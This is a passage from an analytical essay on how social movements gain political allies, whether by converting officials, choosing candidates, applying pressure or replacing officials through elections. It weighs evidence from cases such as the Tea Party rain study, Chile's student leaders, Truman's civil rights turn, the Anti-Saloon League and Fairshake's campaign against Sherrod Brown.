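There are again 60 allies where the movement is strong and 20 where it is weak. If allies and others vote as before, support is again 46 and 22 per cent. Every figure is the same as in the earlier table, but this time the votes would have been the same even if the tenants had taken no action.

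Prior opinion is the right control here. Among the worried districts, 80 per cent have an ally and support for the bill is 58 per cent, whether the movement is strong or weak, so the control correctly removes the apparent effect.

Officials can also influence movements, which is reverse causation in the strict sense. If strong tenants' groups emerge in 60 of the 80 districts with allies, perhaps because friendly legislators lend them offices and publicity, and in 40 of the 120 districts without allies, the first table is again the same. Pettinicchio's results for House hearings and disability protests suggest that officials sometimes do influence movements.

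A sensible rule is to control for whatever was settled before the movement began and not for anything the movement may have changed, but this is hard to apply to a movement that lasts for decades. Over the period Meyer and Minkoff study, the number of Black members of Congress rose from 3 to about 20, and the share of eligible Black Americans registered to vote rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds at its highest. They use both figures as political conditions, but suggest that each could also be an achievement of the movement. Controlling for them removes some of the movement's influence, but an analyst who leaves them out may credit activists with the effects of Black migration to Northern cities.

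The mediation model is more vulnerable to this objection than to the charge of circularity. Meyer and Minkoff note that researchers who compare places tend to assume that whatever produces movements is roughly the same everywhere. They cite a 1994 study by Amenta and his co-authors of Share Our Wealth, Senator Huey Long's 1930s movement, as an example. Amenta and Elliott's comparison of 48 states seems to depend on the same assumption. If voters in some states were unusually keen on pensions, they could have produced both a strong pension movement and a generous pension.

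### What different research designs repair

The simplest way to address reverse causation is to use lagged measures, with the supposed cause measured before the supposed effect. A researcher might record the strength of each tenants' group in one year and the legislator's position two years later. The later position can't have caused the earlier strength. But if the legislator was already friendly before the group formed, she may have attracted it, and a simple lag won't rule this out. It is safer to study only districts that had no ally at the start and see where allies appear.

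Using lagged measures of movement activity does not rule out a common cause. Worried residents might form a tenants' group this year and elect a friendly legislator next year, without the group having contributed to the result. Lags also do not rule out reverse causation, because activists can respond to an election result they expect. Tenants may organise hard in the spring because polls show a sympathetic candidate winning in November.

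The researcher also has to guess how long an effect takes. In Meyer and Minkoff's data, protest predicted civil rights spending in the same year but not in the following one. They conclude that protest influenced policy directly and immediately. That is possible, but officials normally plan much of a federal budget before the year it covers, so a correlation within one year is weak evidence of which caused the other.

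A natural experiment also deals with common causes. The researcher looks for an accident that strengthened the movement in some places and not in others, for reasons unconnected with local politics. Rain is a good candidate because it keeps people away from rallies, and researchers have used it to study the Tea Party. Suppose it rains on the tenants' founding rallies in 100 districts and stays dry in the other 100, and strong groups develop in 70 of the dry districts and 30 of the wet ones. If a strong group raises the chance of having an ally from 20 to 60 per cent, as in the first example, the dry districts will end up with 48 allies and the wet ones with 32. The 40 extra strong groups will have produced 16 extra allies, or 40 for every 100 groups, which matches the rise from 20 to 60 per cent. If worry about lead produced both the groups and the allies, rain will make no difference to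 the number of allies, and each set of districts will have about 40.

Comparing wet and dry districts works only if rain affected allies solely through the rallies. The comparison misleads if, for example, the wet districts are mostly on the coast and coastal voters have other reasons to dislike the bill. The result also applies only to groups whose formation depended on the weather, so it provides little evidence about groups determined enough to form regardless.

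In a randomised trial, a researcher could choose 100 districts by lot, send paid organisers only to those, and later compare their legislators with those from the other districts. With enough districts, random selection spreads worried residents and friendly incumbents about evenly between the two groups, along with influences that nobody thought to measure. But no one can assign a whole social movement by lot, so lobbying experiments usually randomise something smaller, such as which legislators receive a message or a meeting. These experiments are useful for studying the conversion or activation of people already in office, but they can't show whether a movement can replace them. Legislators also talk to each other, so a meeting with one may influence another in the comparison group.

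Even a perfect trial of the tenants' organisers would not show how much of their effect came through allies, because the lottery assigned organisers, not allies. Suppose the 20 legislators per 100 who would have been allies anyway vote yes 85 per cent of the time, while the 40 extra allies the movement creates are less committed and vote yes 60 per cent of the time. Other legislators still vote yes 10 per cent of the time. The bill then gets 45 votes per 100 legislators in districts with organisers and 25 elsewhere, so the organisers have gained 20 votes per 100. Yet only 68 per cent of allies' votes are yes in districts with organisers, against 85 per cent elsewhere. An analyst who compared only the allies in the two groups would wrongly conclude that the organisers had made their own supporters less likely to vote yes.

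## The case that movements make their own allies

Researchers who think movements make their own allies have mostly argued from history and interviews rather than experiments. They describe three processes. Activists may enter a party and help choose its candidates. They may win over individual legislators by being useful to them for years. Or they may make refusal so damaging to an official that he gives in whatever he thinks of the cause, though it is doubtful that this makes him an ally.

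### Choosing the candidates

Goodwin and Jasper accused political process theorists of treating people's choices as fixed structures. Two of those theorists, McAdam and Tarrow, later turned to elections, where activists plainly do make choices. In *Ballots and Barricades* (2010), they asked why scholars of movements and elections pay each other so little attention, and proposed several links between the two. A movement can join an electoral coalition, become a party, mobilise voters in response to what an election promises or threatens, or pull a party away from the centre. Elections affect movements too, since activists may join a campaign in large numbers and become inactive after a victory.

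McAdam and Tarrow applied their ideas to the American anti-war movement after 2001 and its relations with the Democratic Party. Many opponents of the Iraq war worked for Howard Dean in the 2004 contest for the party's presidential nomination. He lost, but the party made him its chairman a year later. In 2008 it nominated Barack Obama, who had spoken at an anti-war rally in 2002, over Hillary Clinton, who had voted to authorise the war. Activists had helped to nominate a politician who already agreed with them about Iraq, so they did not have to change his mind.

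*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and her co-authors, explains why nominations are an attractive target. It treats a party as a coalition of organised groups and activists who want particular policies and agree on candidates who will deliver them, whereas political scientists often think of a party as a team of politicians who want to win office. Most voters don't follow politics closely enough to notice small differences between candidates. This gives the coalition some room, which the paper calls the "electoral blind spot", to nominate people more committed to its goals than the average voter would like. A group that picks someone who already shares its views also has less need to watch or threaten her once she is in office.

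A small group can sway a primary more easily than a general election. Suppose one of 200 districts in the tenants' state is safe for the governing party, which usually wins it by 6,000 votes to 4,000. The sitting legislator retires, and 1,500 people plan to vote in the party's primary, 600 of them for a candidate with no interest in lead, 500 for a supporter of testing and 400 for someone else. If 100 tenants switch from the first candidate to the supporter of testing, she wins by 600 to 500 and then takes the seat. If the same 100 people switched sides in the general election, they would only cut the winner's lead from 2,000 to 1,800.

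Landlords can make the same calculation, and they may have more money. Because the theory covers every kind of organised group, it explains how the tenants could get an ally nominated but doesn't imply that they usually will. The tenants also need the other groups in the coalition to accept their candidate. The theory is mainly about the United States, where primary elections give outsiders an unusually easy way into a party.

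In *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Schlozman studies movements that gained a permanent place in a party, as organised labour did with the Democrats during the New Deal and the Christian Right did with the Republicans from the 1970s. Each movement offered its party votes, money, volunteers and networks that the party could not easily find elsewhere, and in return influenced the party's priorities for decades. A party tied to a movement in this way keeps producing sympathetic officials long after the original bargain.

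Schlozman also studied three movements that failed to gain a lasting place: the abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War. Including these failures makes his book better evidence than a history of labour alone would be. But his explanation for them partly supports the other side. Party leaders accept a movement when they expect it to help them build a majority, and reject it when it would drive away too many other supporters. The movement also has to compromise and keep its radicals in check. So a movement can make itself more attractive to a party, but people already in power decide whether to accept it.

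### Chile's student leaders

In 2011 Chilean students occupied schools and universities and marched for months, demanding free public education and an end to profit-making in education. Camila Vallejo led the student federation at the University of Chile, and Giorgio Jackson led the one at the Catholic University. At the end of the year Gabriel Boric beat Vallejo in the election for her post. In November 2013 all three won seats in the Chamber of Deputies, along with Karol Cariola, another student activist.

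Vallejo and Cariola, both Communists, ran as part of the centre-left coalition of Michelle Bachelet, who won the presidency. Jackson ran outside the coalition, which chose not to run candidates against him. In the far south, Boric beat candidates from both main coalitions. Boric and Jackson then helped build a new alliance, the Broad Front, which won 20 seats in the Chamber in 2017. After huge protests over inequality in 2019, Boric and other politicians signed an agreement to hold a referendum on a new constitution. He won the presidency in December 2021 with about 56 per cent of the vote, and Vallejo and Jackson joined his cabinet.

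The Chilean student movement is a clear case of replacement, since the new officials had led the protests themselves. *A Strategic Approach to the Alliance-Formation Process Between Activists and Legislators in Chile* (López Moreno, 2023) cites it as an example of a movement that preferred to promote its own leaders to Congress rather than join forces with a party. That description fits Boric better than Vallejo and Cariola, who already belonged to a long-established party.

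But the students' first big policy gain did not depend on having their own people in office. Bachelet promised free higher education during the 2013 campaign, when the student leaders were still candidates. The government introduced free tuition for poorer students in 2016, when the student leaders held four of the Chamber's 120 seats. The protests seem to have changed what established politicians would promise before changing who held office. Boric became president ten years after the marches, helped by a second wave of protest and by voters who feared his far-right opponent.

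The bigger problem is that people tell this story because it ended in the presidential palace. Francisco Figueroa, who had been vice-president of Vallejo's student federation, also ran for Congress in 2013 and lost. Elsewhere, many protest leaders must have run for office and disappeared from the record. *Movement Emergence and Success* criticizes movement research in general for relying heavily on single case studies of major movements. Scholars call it selection on the dependent variable when researchers choose cases by the outcome they want to explain.

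Andrews's comparison of Mississippi counties avoids much of this problem because it includes places where the civil rights movement was weak. Studies that measure the effect of election campaigns, including losing ones, are a better guide to the odds of success than the Chilean case.

### Winning over legislators one at a time

In 2010 Osvaldo Andrade, the president of Chile's Socialist Party, said he did not agree with same-sex marriage and that Chilean society was not ready for it. A researcher going by party labels would have counted him as an ally of the LGBT+ movement. López Moreno uses the episode to argue that shared ideology is not enough to produce an alliance, and that activists have to build one.

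He counts someone as an ally only if they work with activists on things like drafting bills, holding press conferences and taking part in committee meetings. Voting the right way is not enough, so allies in his sense are close to champions. He interviewed 66 activists from 29 labour, environmental and LGBT+ organisations, 12 legislators whom activists had named as allies, and 8 senior government officials who were not allies but had worked on the same issues.

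López Moreno concludes that an alliance needs tactical capacity and socially skilled leadership. Tactical capacity is the organisation's ability to show legislators that it is competent and can adapt to the way Congress works. Socially skilled leadership creates personal trust. He divides this skill into framing, which means fitting an argument to the listener's interests, and goal-directedness, a willingness to accept slow and partial progress.

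Every organisation with an ally lobbied steadily and gave legislators useful information, even when its issue was not on the agenda. Small environmental and LGBT+ groups that turned up only at the height of a campaign, mostly to describe their grievances, had no allies. Legislators expected more of unions, which they associated with party connections and big demonstrations. Two small national union organisations lobbied and had party ties but could not mobilise their members, and they had no allies either. One of their board members said legislators would respect them more if they could organise larger protests, but a poor turnout would make them look foolish.

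Activists are just as patient in building relationships with individual senators. One environmental leader, whom López Moreno calls Flavia, described adjusting her approach to each senator's district, interests and temper. Another, Javiera, stayed on good terms with a senator for 16 years, even though the bill they both wanted was stuck, because he helped her on other matters. Activists are bargaining in a sense, but they mostly offer draft amendments and research rather than votes. Even the unions, whose leaders usually belonged to parties, avoided campaigning in elections.

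López Moreno acknowledges a weakness in this evidence. A legislator who works with a group will naturally describe it as capable and its leaders as trustworthy, so the two conditions might be results of the alliance. To get around this, he looks at two relationships that changed over time.

In one case, the founders of a new LGBT+ organisation had training in public policy and knew politicians in several parties. Daniela, a right-wing legislator who sympathised with the movement, got to know them, but for almost two years they only talked. The organisation then drafted a civil unions bill with a local university and began attending Congress with detailed proposals. Daniela started turning its suggestions into amendments, and they planned together how to fight for them. The organisation had these leaders from the start, but the alliance formed only after it improved its lobbying.

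In the other case, a well-funded environmental organisation lost the support of Juan, a left-wing legislator it had worked with for years. Its head, Clara, took over as its contact with Congress and insisted on passing their joint bill unchanged. Juan thought only a weaker version could become law. The organisation publicly denounced him as an opponent of environmental protection, and he resolved never to work with it again. The organisation still had its research and reputation, so López Moreno attributes the break to the change in leadership.

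Both stories have other possible explanations. Daniela may have needed more help once Congress was debating civil unions. Clara and Juan disagreed about how much to give up, and a more tactful leader with the same demands might have lost him too. López Moreno also interviewed only legislators who had become allies, so he cannot say how many others met a capable, likeable activist and did nothing. His evidence suggests that these qualities help, but two cases are not enough to call both necessary.

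A more basic difficulty is that the allies already leaned towards the cause. The environmental allies cited degrees in subjects such as geography or biology. Half of the labour allies had taken part in small unions before entering national politics, and the others had strong ideological commitments. LGBT+ allies spoke of friends and family or of believing they should protect marginalised groups. Two of them had supported the movement in the early 2000s despite scorn from constituents and colleagues. So the activists activated people who were already sympathetic, choosing them well and getting much more out of them, but the interviews show little sign that they converted anyone.

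Activation can still extend a legislator's support to new issues. Mauro, an LGBT+ leader, claimed that one allied deputy would agree to legislate on albino bats if he asked her, because she trusted him after years of work. That is an activist's boast, but if it is even partly true, trust built on one issue can win support on another that the legislator had never considered. A researcher who recorded only her earlier views on the new issue would count her support as a conversion.

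### Officials who act under pressure

In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of Black railway porters, wanted President Roosevelt to stop discrimination in the defence industry. The administration had given vague assurances for months. Milkis and Tichenor recount in *Rivalry and Reform* that Randolph organised support for a march of 100,000 people on Washington. Roosevelt resisted at first but feared embarrassment and violence in the capital. He then issued Executive Order 8802, which banned discrimination in government and the defence industries, and set up a committee to enforce it.

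Randolph needed Roosevelt to think that refusing would be worse than agreeing, even if he cared no more about Black workers in June than he had in May. Assertive action in the mediation model works in the same way, but Amenta and his colleagues still expect most movements that seek new benefits to need some sympathetic officials. Researchers who stress compulsion doubt this, and argue that movements should look for ways to make refusal worse for officials instead of looking for sympathetic ones.

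Suppose the governor of the tenants' state would lose 30,000 votes by signing the lead bill, and the tenants can take 20,000 from him if he vetoes it. A governor who doesn't care about lead will veto it. One who would give up 15,000 votes to pass the bill will sign, because he loses only 10,000 more votes by signing than by vetoing. If the tenants can take 40,000 votes from him for a veto, the indifferent governor will sign too. But a governor who would give up 15,000 votes to stop the bill will still veto it, because he loses only 10,000 more votes by vetoing than by signing. Sympathy isn't necessary in this example, but it reduces the pressure the tenants need, and a movement with limited power may not be able to succeed without it.

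President Truman is the best-known test of the argument. He used racist language in private, and early in his presidency he defended the slow pace of racial reform. But by the end of 1948 he had proposed civil rights laws and ordered the desegregation of the armed forces. Scholars of political opportunity usually attribute the change to the Cold War, when segregation and lynching embarrassed the United States as it competed with the Soviet Union for influence abroad.

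The sociologist Joshua Bloom argues in *The Dynamics of Opportunity and Insurgent Practice* (2015) that activists turned this general embarrassment into pressure that Truman could not ignore. Mad Sociologist Blog's *On the Political Willingness to Tear It All Down* (2015) summarises his account. The activists were Black anti-colonialists such as Paul Robeson and W. E. B. Du Bois, who saw American racism as part of the same system as colonial rule in Africa and Asia. They asked the United Nations to intervene against lynching and organised street protests. Bloom adds in *Pathways of Insurgency* that they aimed to split the Democratic Party. Their chance came in September 1946, when Truman dismissed Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary and a favourite of progressives. Wallace looked likely to run against him in 1948 and take progressive and Black voters, so Truman adopted a civil rights programme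 to keep those voters.

Bloom used event structure analysis, in which a researcher puts events in order and asks whether each could have happened without the earlier ones. This forces him to state every causal step, so critics can dispute particular steps. But the answers still depend on his judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

Other writers give more weight to Truman's own feelings. In *American Heritage*, the historian William Leuchtenburg presented the change as a conversion and described how Truman's family kept retelling the story of what they had suffered at the hands of Union forces in the Civil War. Geoffrey Jensen thinks it plausible that Truman's service in the First World War made him value the service of Black soldiers. The Truman Library Institute's *To Secure These Rights* describes a coalition of some forty civil rights, labour, religious and veterans' groups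 that formed in August 1946, and says Black advocates had good reason to expect a sympathetic hearing from the federal government.

The dates do not show how much the anti-colonialists influenced Truman. On 19 September 1946 Walter White, the head of the NAACP, told Truman about a Black sergeant whom a policeman in South Carolina had beaten and blinded. The next day Truman wrote to his attorney general suggesting a commission on racial violence. He dismissed Wallace the same day, and Robeson led his own delegation to the White House three days later. The anti-colonialists had first petitioned the United Nations in June, so they may well have influenced Truman, but White's story may have too. The case for electoral pressure is stronger for 1948. In November 1947 Truman's adviser Clark Clifford gave him a memorandum that predicted Wallace would run and urged Truman to court Black voters in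 Northern cities.

Whatever his motives, Truman did not become an ally of the radicals. Bloom argues that his new alliances with White, Randolph and other mainstream leaders helped him repress the radicals. A critic of Leuchtenburg in American Heritage's *Truman And Civil Rights* points out that Truman's 1947 loyalty programme treated interracial friendships as possible evidence of subversion, and his attorney general's list of subversive organisations included civil rights groups. If Bloom is right, the anti-colonialists lost their movement even as they won much of the policy they had demanded.

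Activists can also apply pressure without approaching an official. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (Young and Schwartz 2014) argues that movements can change government policy by targeting the corporations and other institutions that oppose a reform, whose leaders are unelected but have influence over politicians. If protest makes opposition too expensive or difficult for these institutions, they stop pressing politicians to block the reform, and politicians who had been obeying them are free to pass it. In the tenants' state, members might withhold rent from the largest landlords until the landlords' association drops its campaign against the lead bill. Legislators who had opposed the bill to please landlords would then lose their reason to vote against it.

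The Birmingham campaign of 1963 worked partly this way. Civil rights protesters boycotted and occupied shops in the city centre, and in May business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms. Bull Connor, the official who ran the police, denounced the agreement. In July the city council repealed the segregation laws. Young and Schwartz support their argument with five cases where mass pressure on institutions contributed to a policy change. Because all five are successes, they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

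An official who acts only under pressure may stop when the pressure stops. Randolph called off his march once Roosevelt had signed the order. Milkis and Tichenor write that its ban never met Randolph's expectations, and the committee that enforced it closed in 1946 after Congress cut off its funding. In 1948 Randolph had to threaten a campaign of draft resistance before Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate.

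Truman's later conduct fits this objection less well. Wallace won under 3 per cent of the vote in 1948 and was no longer a threat, yet Truman kept sending civil rights measures to Congress, where Southern Democrats blocked them, according to the Truman Library Institute's *Truman Civil Rights Symposium*. Perhaps he had come to believe in them or still needed Black voters in the North. His successor also finished carrying out his military order. Concessions are safest when a later official would have to undo them visibly, and most fragile when they need new money every year. Recruiting allies instead of pressuring officials does not remove the risk, since allies can also drift from a movement's goals once in office.

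### What would count against the view

Close primaries offer a fair test of the claim that movements create allies by choosing candidates. Suppose the tenants endorse candidates in 40 open primaries in safe districts, and 20 narrowly win while 20 narrowly lose. Suppose also that all 20 winners support lead testing, as do 15 of the 20 rivals who beat the tenants' other candidates. Most of the seats the tenants' candidates won would then probably have gone to a supporter anyway, so the tenants have gained about five allies rather than 20. If all 20 rivals support testing, the tenants have gained none.

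A researcher could test the claim about personal ties by listing legislators with no history on an issue and following them as some organisations improve their lobbying and others do not. If new champions keep coming only from people who were already sympathetic, activists are finding allies and putting them to work. That is valuable, but it doesn't explain why those people were sympathetic in the first place. López Moreno's twelve legislators seem to fit this pattern so far.

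Officials who faced heavy pressure and did not move would be evidence against the view that movements can compel officials to act. Milkis and Tichenor mention several such clashes. Activists in the AIDS group ACT UP regarded President Reagan as irrevocably hostile and thought he had done nothing urgent to prevent deaths. After the group's protests, however, drug regulators sped up access to treatments and a drug company cut a price. This contrast fits Young and Schwartz's advice about where to apply pressure, but it counts against the idea that enough pressure will move any official. If a full list of such campaigns showed that presidents gave in only when they were already sympathetic, Roosevelt's order would look like the act of a half-willing president who needed some pressure, and Randolph would have been lucky to face him rather than a more hostile president.

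## Replacing officials through elections

A movement that endorses a winning candidate has gained an ally only if someone less sympathetic would otherwise have won. Counting victories can't establish this, because activists like to back likely winners and movements tend to grow where voters already agree with them. Four economists addressed this problem by using the weather on one day in April 2009 as a natural experiment.

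### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party held its first big national protests on 15 April 2009, the federal tax filing deadline. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry.

Some counties are wet every April and may differ politically from dry ones, so the economists compared counties with similar historical chances of rain. They also controlled for region, population, income, race and earlier election results. Among counties alike in these ways, rain on that Wednesday was close to random. Rain cut attendance at the rallies by about half. It did not predict how counties had voted in 2008 or how their representatives had voted in Congress before the rallies, which suggests that the counties with and without rain that day were similar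 beforehand.

| Outcome | Where the rally day was dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | About 13 per cent more |
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | Roughly double |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of county population | 1.0 percentage point higher (average 15.0) |
| Republican share of the vote in a congressional district | 1.9 percentage points higher |
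| Chance that a Democratic incumbent retired before the 2010 election | 9.4 percentage points higher |
| Sitting representatives' conservative voting score in 2010, out of 100 | 3.2 to 4.3 points higher |

The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out more Republican voters rather than won over Democrats. In a survey shortly before the election, people in dry districts also rated their likelihood of voting 6.7 percentage points higher. Madestam and colleagues estimate that each extra protester led to about twelve extra Republican votes, far more than the protesters could have cast themselves. They think future organisers met at the rallies and spent the next eighteen months recruiting and persuading their neighbours.

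A gain of 1.9 points changes who holds a seat only in a close race. It would elect a Republican heading for 49 per cent in a two-candidate contest, but not one heading for 45 per cent. Retirements can also lead to replacement, because the other party can win an open seat more easily. But only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in the analysis retired, and the estimated effect is twice the overall retirement rate, so its exact size is doubtful.

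The voting scores come from the American Conservative Union, a lobby group that rates members of Congress on selected votes. The difference in 2010 amounts to about one extra conservative vote out of 24 by representatives already in office. The average Republican scored about 85 points higher than the average Democrat. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican therefore changed the score of a district's representative about twenty times as much as a dry rally changed a sitting member's.

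### How far to trust the rain

Using rain in this way assumes that it affected the election only through the rallies. In *Rain, rain, go away*, the political scientist Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, each of which might be another way for rain to affect the result. He calculates that many of these effects are strong enough to overturn numerous published findings. Casanueva (2024), who used rain and heat to study Spain's Indignados protests in *From the Street to the Polls*, acknowledges that weather can also affect voting through the economy, health and migration.

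How serious this problem is depends on how the rain affected votes. Madestam and colleagues found that local newspapers ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party in the week of a rainy rally. If rain kept reporters away as well as protesters, the figure of twelve votes per protester is too high. But the rallies would still have changed the election, since press coverage of a rally results from the movement's work. The problem would be more serious if rain changed votes in a way that had nothing to do with the rallies, but it is hard to think how a single wet day in April 2009 could have done that in November 2010. In comments quoted in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), Gaurav Sood likewise considers studies of brief, local weather less suspect than studies of droughts or climate. However, a wet day often falls in a wet month, which could affect more than a rally.

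Sood also warns that researchers can choose among many ways to measure rain and may pick the one that gives the strongest result. Madestam and colleagues tried several, and most of their findings held when they raised the threshold for counting a day as rainy. But when they used only weather stations within ten miles of the centre of each area, the effects on political beliefs and on voting in Congress in 2009 shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

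One storm can also soak a hundred neighbouring counties. PoliSciData's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall’s Effect on Turnout* summarises research showing that this clustering makes estimates based on rainfall less certain than they appear. The 588 rainy counties in the Tea Party study may reflect only a few weather systems. If those storms happened to miss areas that were already turning Republican, the study's estimate would count that trend as an effect of the rallies.

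The economists checked for this by repeating the analysis with the rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected a Tea Party rally. About 9 per cent of these days produced an effect larger than the real one for the Republican vote share, and the figure was the same for the 2010 voting scores. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent, so neither result is secure by itself. When the economists combined all their outcomes, the figure fell to about 3 per cent. The evidence that the rallies strengthened the movement and helped Republicans is therefore fairly good, but the individual estimates are less certain.

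The approach has been hard to apply to other protests. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, tried it on the marches of 21 January 2017, which drew about three million people, and found that rain did not predict attendance. They then used an algorithm to select the best predictor from 50 weather measures, which was unusual temperature. With that measure, they estimate that 1,000 extra marchers in a county raised turnout in 2018 and raised the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates by about 13 percentage points, with most of the gain going to white women.

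This study adds only a little support. Its estimate is in the same direction as the Tea Party result but is very large. Its data also show smaller marches where the day was unusually warm for January, which most people would not expect.

### Electing policies or affecting them

The dry-weather rallies both won votes for Republicans and slightly shifted the positions of sitting representatives. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked which kind of influence matters more in general. On one view, candidates change their positions to win votes, so a stronger opponent pulls an incumbent towards the opponent's side. On the other, voters expect candidates to follow their own views once elected, so they don't believe promises to moderate and can only choose between fixed positions.

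Lee and his co-authors studied very close elections to the House of Representatives. When a few hundred votes decide a race, chance plays a large part in who wins, so districts that Democrats barely won should resemble districts they barely lost. Comparing strongly and weakly Democratic districts would be less informative, because their voters want different things. The winning party also has an advantage at the next election because its candidate is now the incumbent. Narrow wins therefore make a party stronger at that election in some districts than in others, largely by chance.

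The researchers then looked at how these districts' representatives voted after the next election. A hypothetical example shows how this separates the two kinds of influence. Suppose Democrats barely won 100 districts and barely lost another 100. At the next election, they win 75 of the first group and 25 of the second. On a scale where 100 is the most liberal voting record, Democrats average 80 and Republicans 20 in both groups. The overall average is therefore 65 in the first group and 35 in the second. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the first group having 50 more Democrats, not from any representative voting differently.

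If representatives also adjusted to the stronger Democratic party, the gap would be wider. If it were 38 points, for example, replacement would still account for 30, and the other 8 would come from representatives of either party voting more liberally than they would have elsewhere.

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* concludes that voters "merely elect policies", because a party's strength in a district had no effect on how its representative voted. Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012, and reached the same result.

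This suggests that the tenants gain by replacing a hostile legislator rather than by changing how he votes. If they make the friendlier party more competitive in his district but fail to beat him, they should expect him to keep voting much as before.

But the research concerns a party's general strength, while a movement usually makes a narrower threat. A legislator might give way on lead testing, an issue he hardly cares about, without becoming noticeably more liberal overall. The Tea Party could also threaten Republicans with a primary challenger, a danger that depends little on the Democrats' strength. A shift of one vote in 24 under that kind of pressure is compatible with what Lee and his co-authors found.

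Replacing one party with the other also helps a movement only if the parties disagree about its issue. When each party contains supporters and opponents of the cause, the movement has to choose between individual candidates.

### The Anti-Saloon League

Alcohol divided both American parties in the early twentieth century. The Anti-Saloon League, which grew out of Protestant churches in Ohio in the 1890s, wanted to ban the alcohol trade. Its best-known strategist was a lawyer, Wayne Wheeler. According to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2025), he did not care about a candidate's party as long as the candidate was "dry" (in favour of prohibition).

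Shmoop's study guide *Wayne Wheeler in 18th and 21st Amendments* describes Wheeler's method as combining a motivated minority with swing votes. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a district and the "wet" candidate, who opposes prohibition, is ahead by 5,100 to 4,900. If 150 of his supporters switch to his opponent because of alcohol, he loses by 4,950 to 5,050. Those 1.5 per cent of voters decide the result, even though most of the others may have voted on other issues.

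The method requires voters who will desert their usual party. If the League's supporters had always voted Republican whatever the candidate thought of alcohol, neither party would have had a reason to court them. It helped that the League kept to one issue. The older Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned for women's suffrage and prison reform, so a candidate who agreed with it about drink might still disappoint its members. The League kept lists of dry voters, tracked how officials voted and published election guides. By 1905 it was strong enough to help defeat a sitting governor of Ohio.

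Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* credits the League and its allies with overseeing the 1916 election of the two-thirds majorities needed in Congress to propose a constitutional amendment. On 1 August 1917 the Senate approved the amendment by 65 votes to 20. Democrats voted 36 to 12 in favour (75 per cent) and Republicans 29 to 8 (78 per cent). Party was therefore almost no help in predicting a senator's vote, as one would expect if the League had been selecting individuals.

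Nobody knows how many of those senators and representatives would have won without the League. The First World War helped the cause by making sacrifice patriotic and German-style beer suspect, and wartime feeling may have won over some waverers in August. But the United States entered the war in April 1917, five months after the election, so wartime feeling can't explain why voters chose so many dry candidates. Prohibition's existing popularity is a better rival explanation, though temperance campaigners such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had spent more than a generation shaping public opinion by teaching Americans about the dangers of drink.

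TIME's *Prohibition Happy League* reported that after an election in the mid-1920s, Wheeler counted 319 dry and 105 wet members of the House, and 72 dry and 24 wet senators. He had an interest in a high count, and his count included everyone who voted dry for whatever reason. The League could lose even in Minnesota, where TIME reported that it customarily decided which Republican and Farmer-Labor candidates were nominated for Congress. In St Paul it became dissatisfied with the incumbent, Oscar Keller, and ran a new candidate against him in the primary. Melvin Maas, a 28-year-old wet bond salesman, won more votes than his dry opponents combined, so he would have won even if all their votes had gone to one candidate.

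### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake, an industry group, also supports candidates of both parties on a single issue. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its money comes mainly from cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. It isn't a movement by the definition Amenta and colleagues use, because it doesn't mobilise ordinary citizens who lack power. But its record is evidence about what election spending can do, which matters to any movement with rich donors.

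Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) reported that by late October 2024 Fairshake had put $140 million into dozens of congressional races and planned to spend over $40 million more. It worked with two linked committees, the conservative-leaning Defend American Jobs and the Democratic-leaning Protect Progress. The Washington Times (2024) described Fairshake's aim as helping the industry's friends and removing its opponents rather than deciding which party controlled Congress.

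The main target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted stricter regulation of cryptocurrency. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024) reports that nearly all of it went on advertising between 13 August and 12 September. Moreno had founded a blockchain company, so the industry didn't need to persuade him. Brown led by six points before the spending, but by October the race was too close to call, and Moreno won in November.

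Common Dreams reported that a Fairshake spokesman took credit for the result. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chairman, later told a cryptocurrency conference that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. The Land's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* quotes him and adds that Congress was by then advancing the industry's priorities unusually fast.

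Both men had reasons to exaggerate. A spokesman wants future donations, and a senator at an industry conference wants to please his hosts. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, while Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate and may have lost even without the advertising. The advertising would have had to switch about two voters in every hundred to decide the race. That is possible with $40 million, but we can't tell from the result whether it happened.

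The money also doesn't explain why Brown lost his chairmanship. Republicans won 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would have taken over the committee even if he had kept his. Trump had embraced cryptocurrency by the spring of 2024 (Fortune, 2024), which gave Republicans in Congress another reason to pass the industry's bills. The case is good evidence that the industry gained a friendly senator in place of a hostile one, but weak evidence that its spending caused the change. The same difficulty arises in judging the effect of AI groups' heavy spending on the 2026 elections.

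Fairshake's effect on its other races is no easier to judge. A committee that supports candidates in nearly four dozen contests can choose many who would have won anyway, which inflates its success rate and lets it claim credit for electing sympathetic officials.

### Where a few votes go furthest

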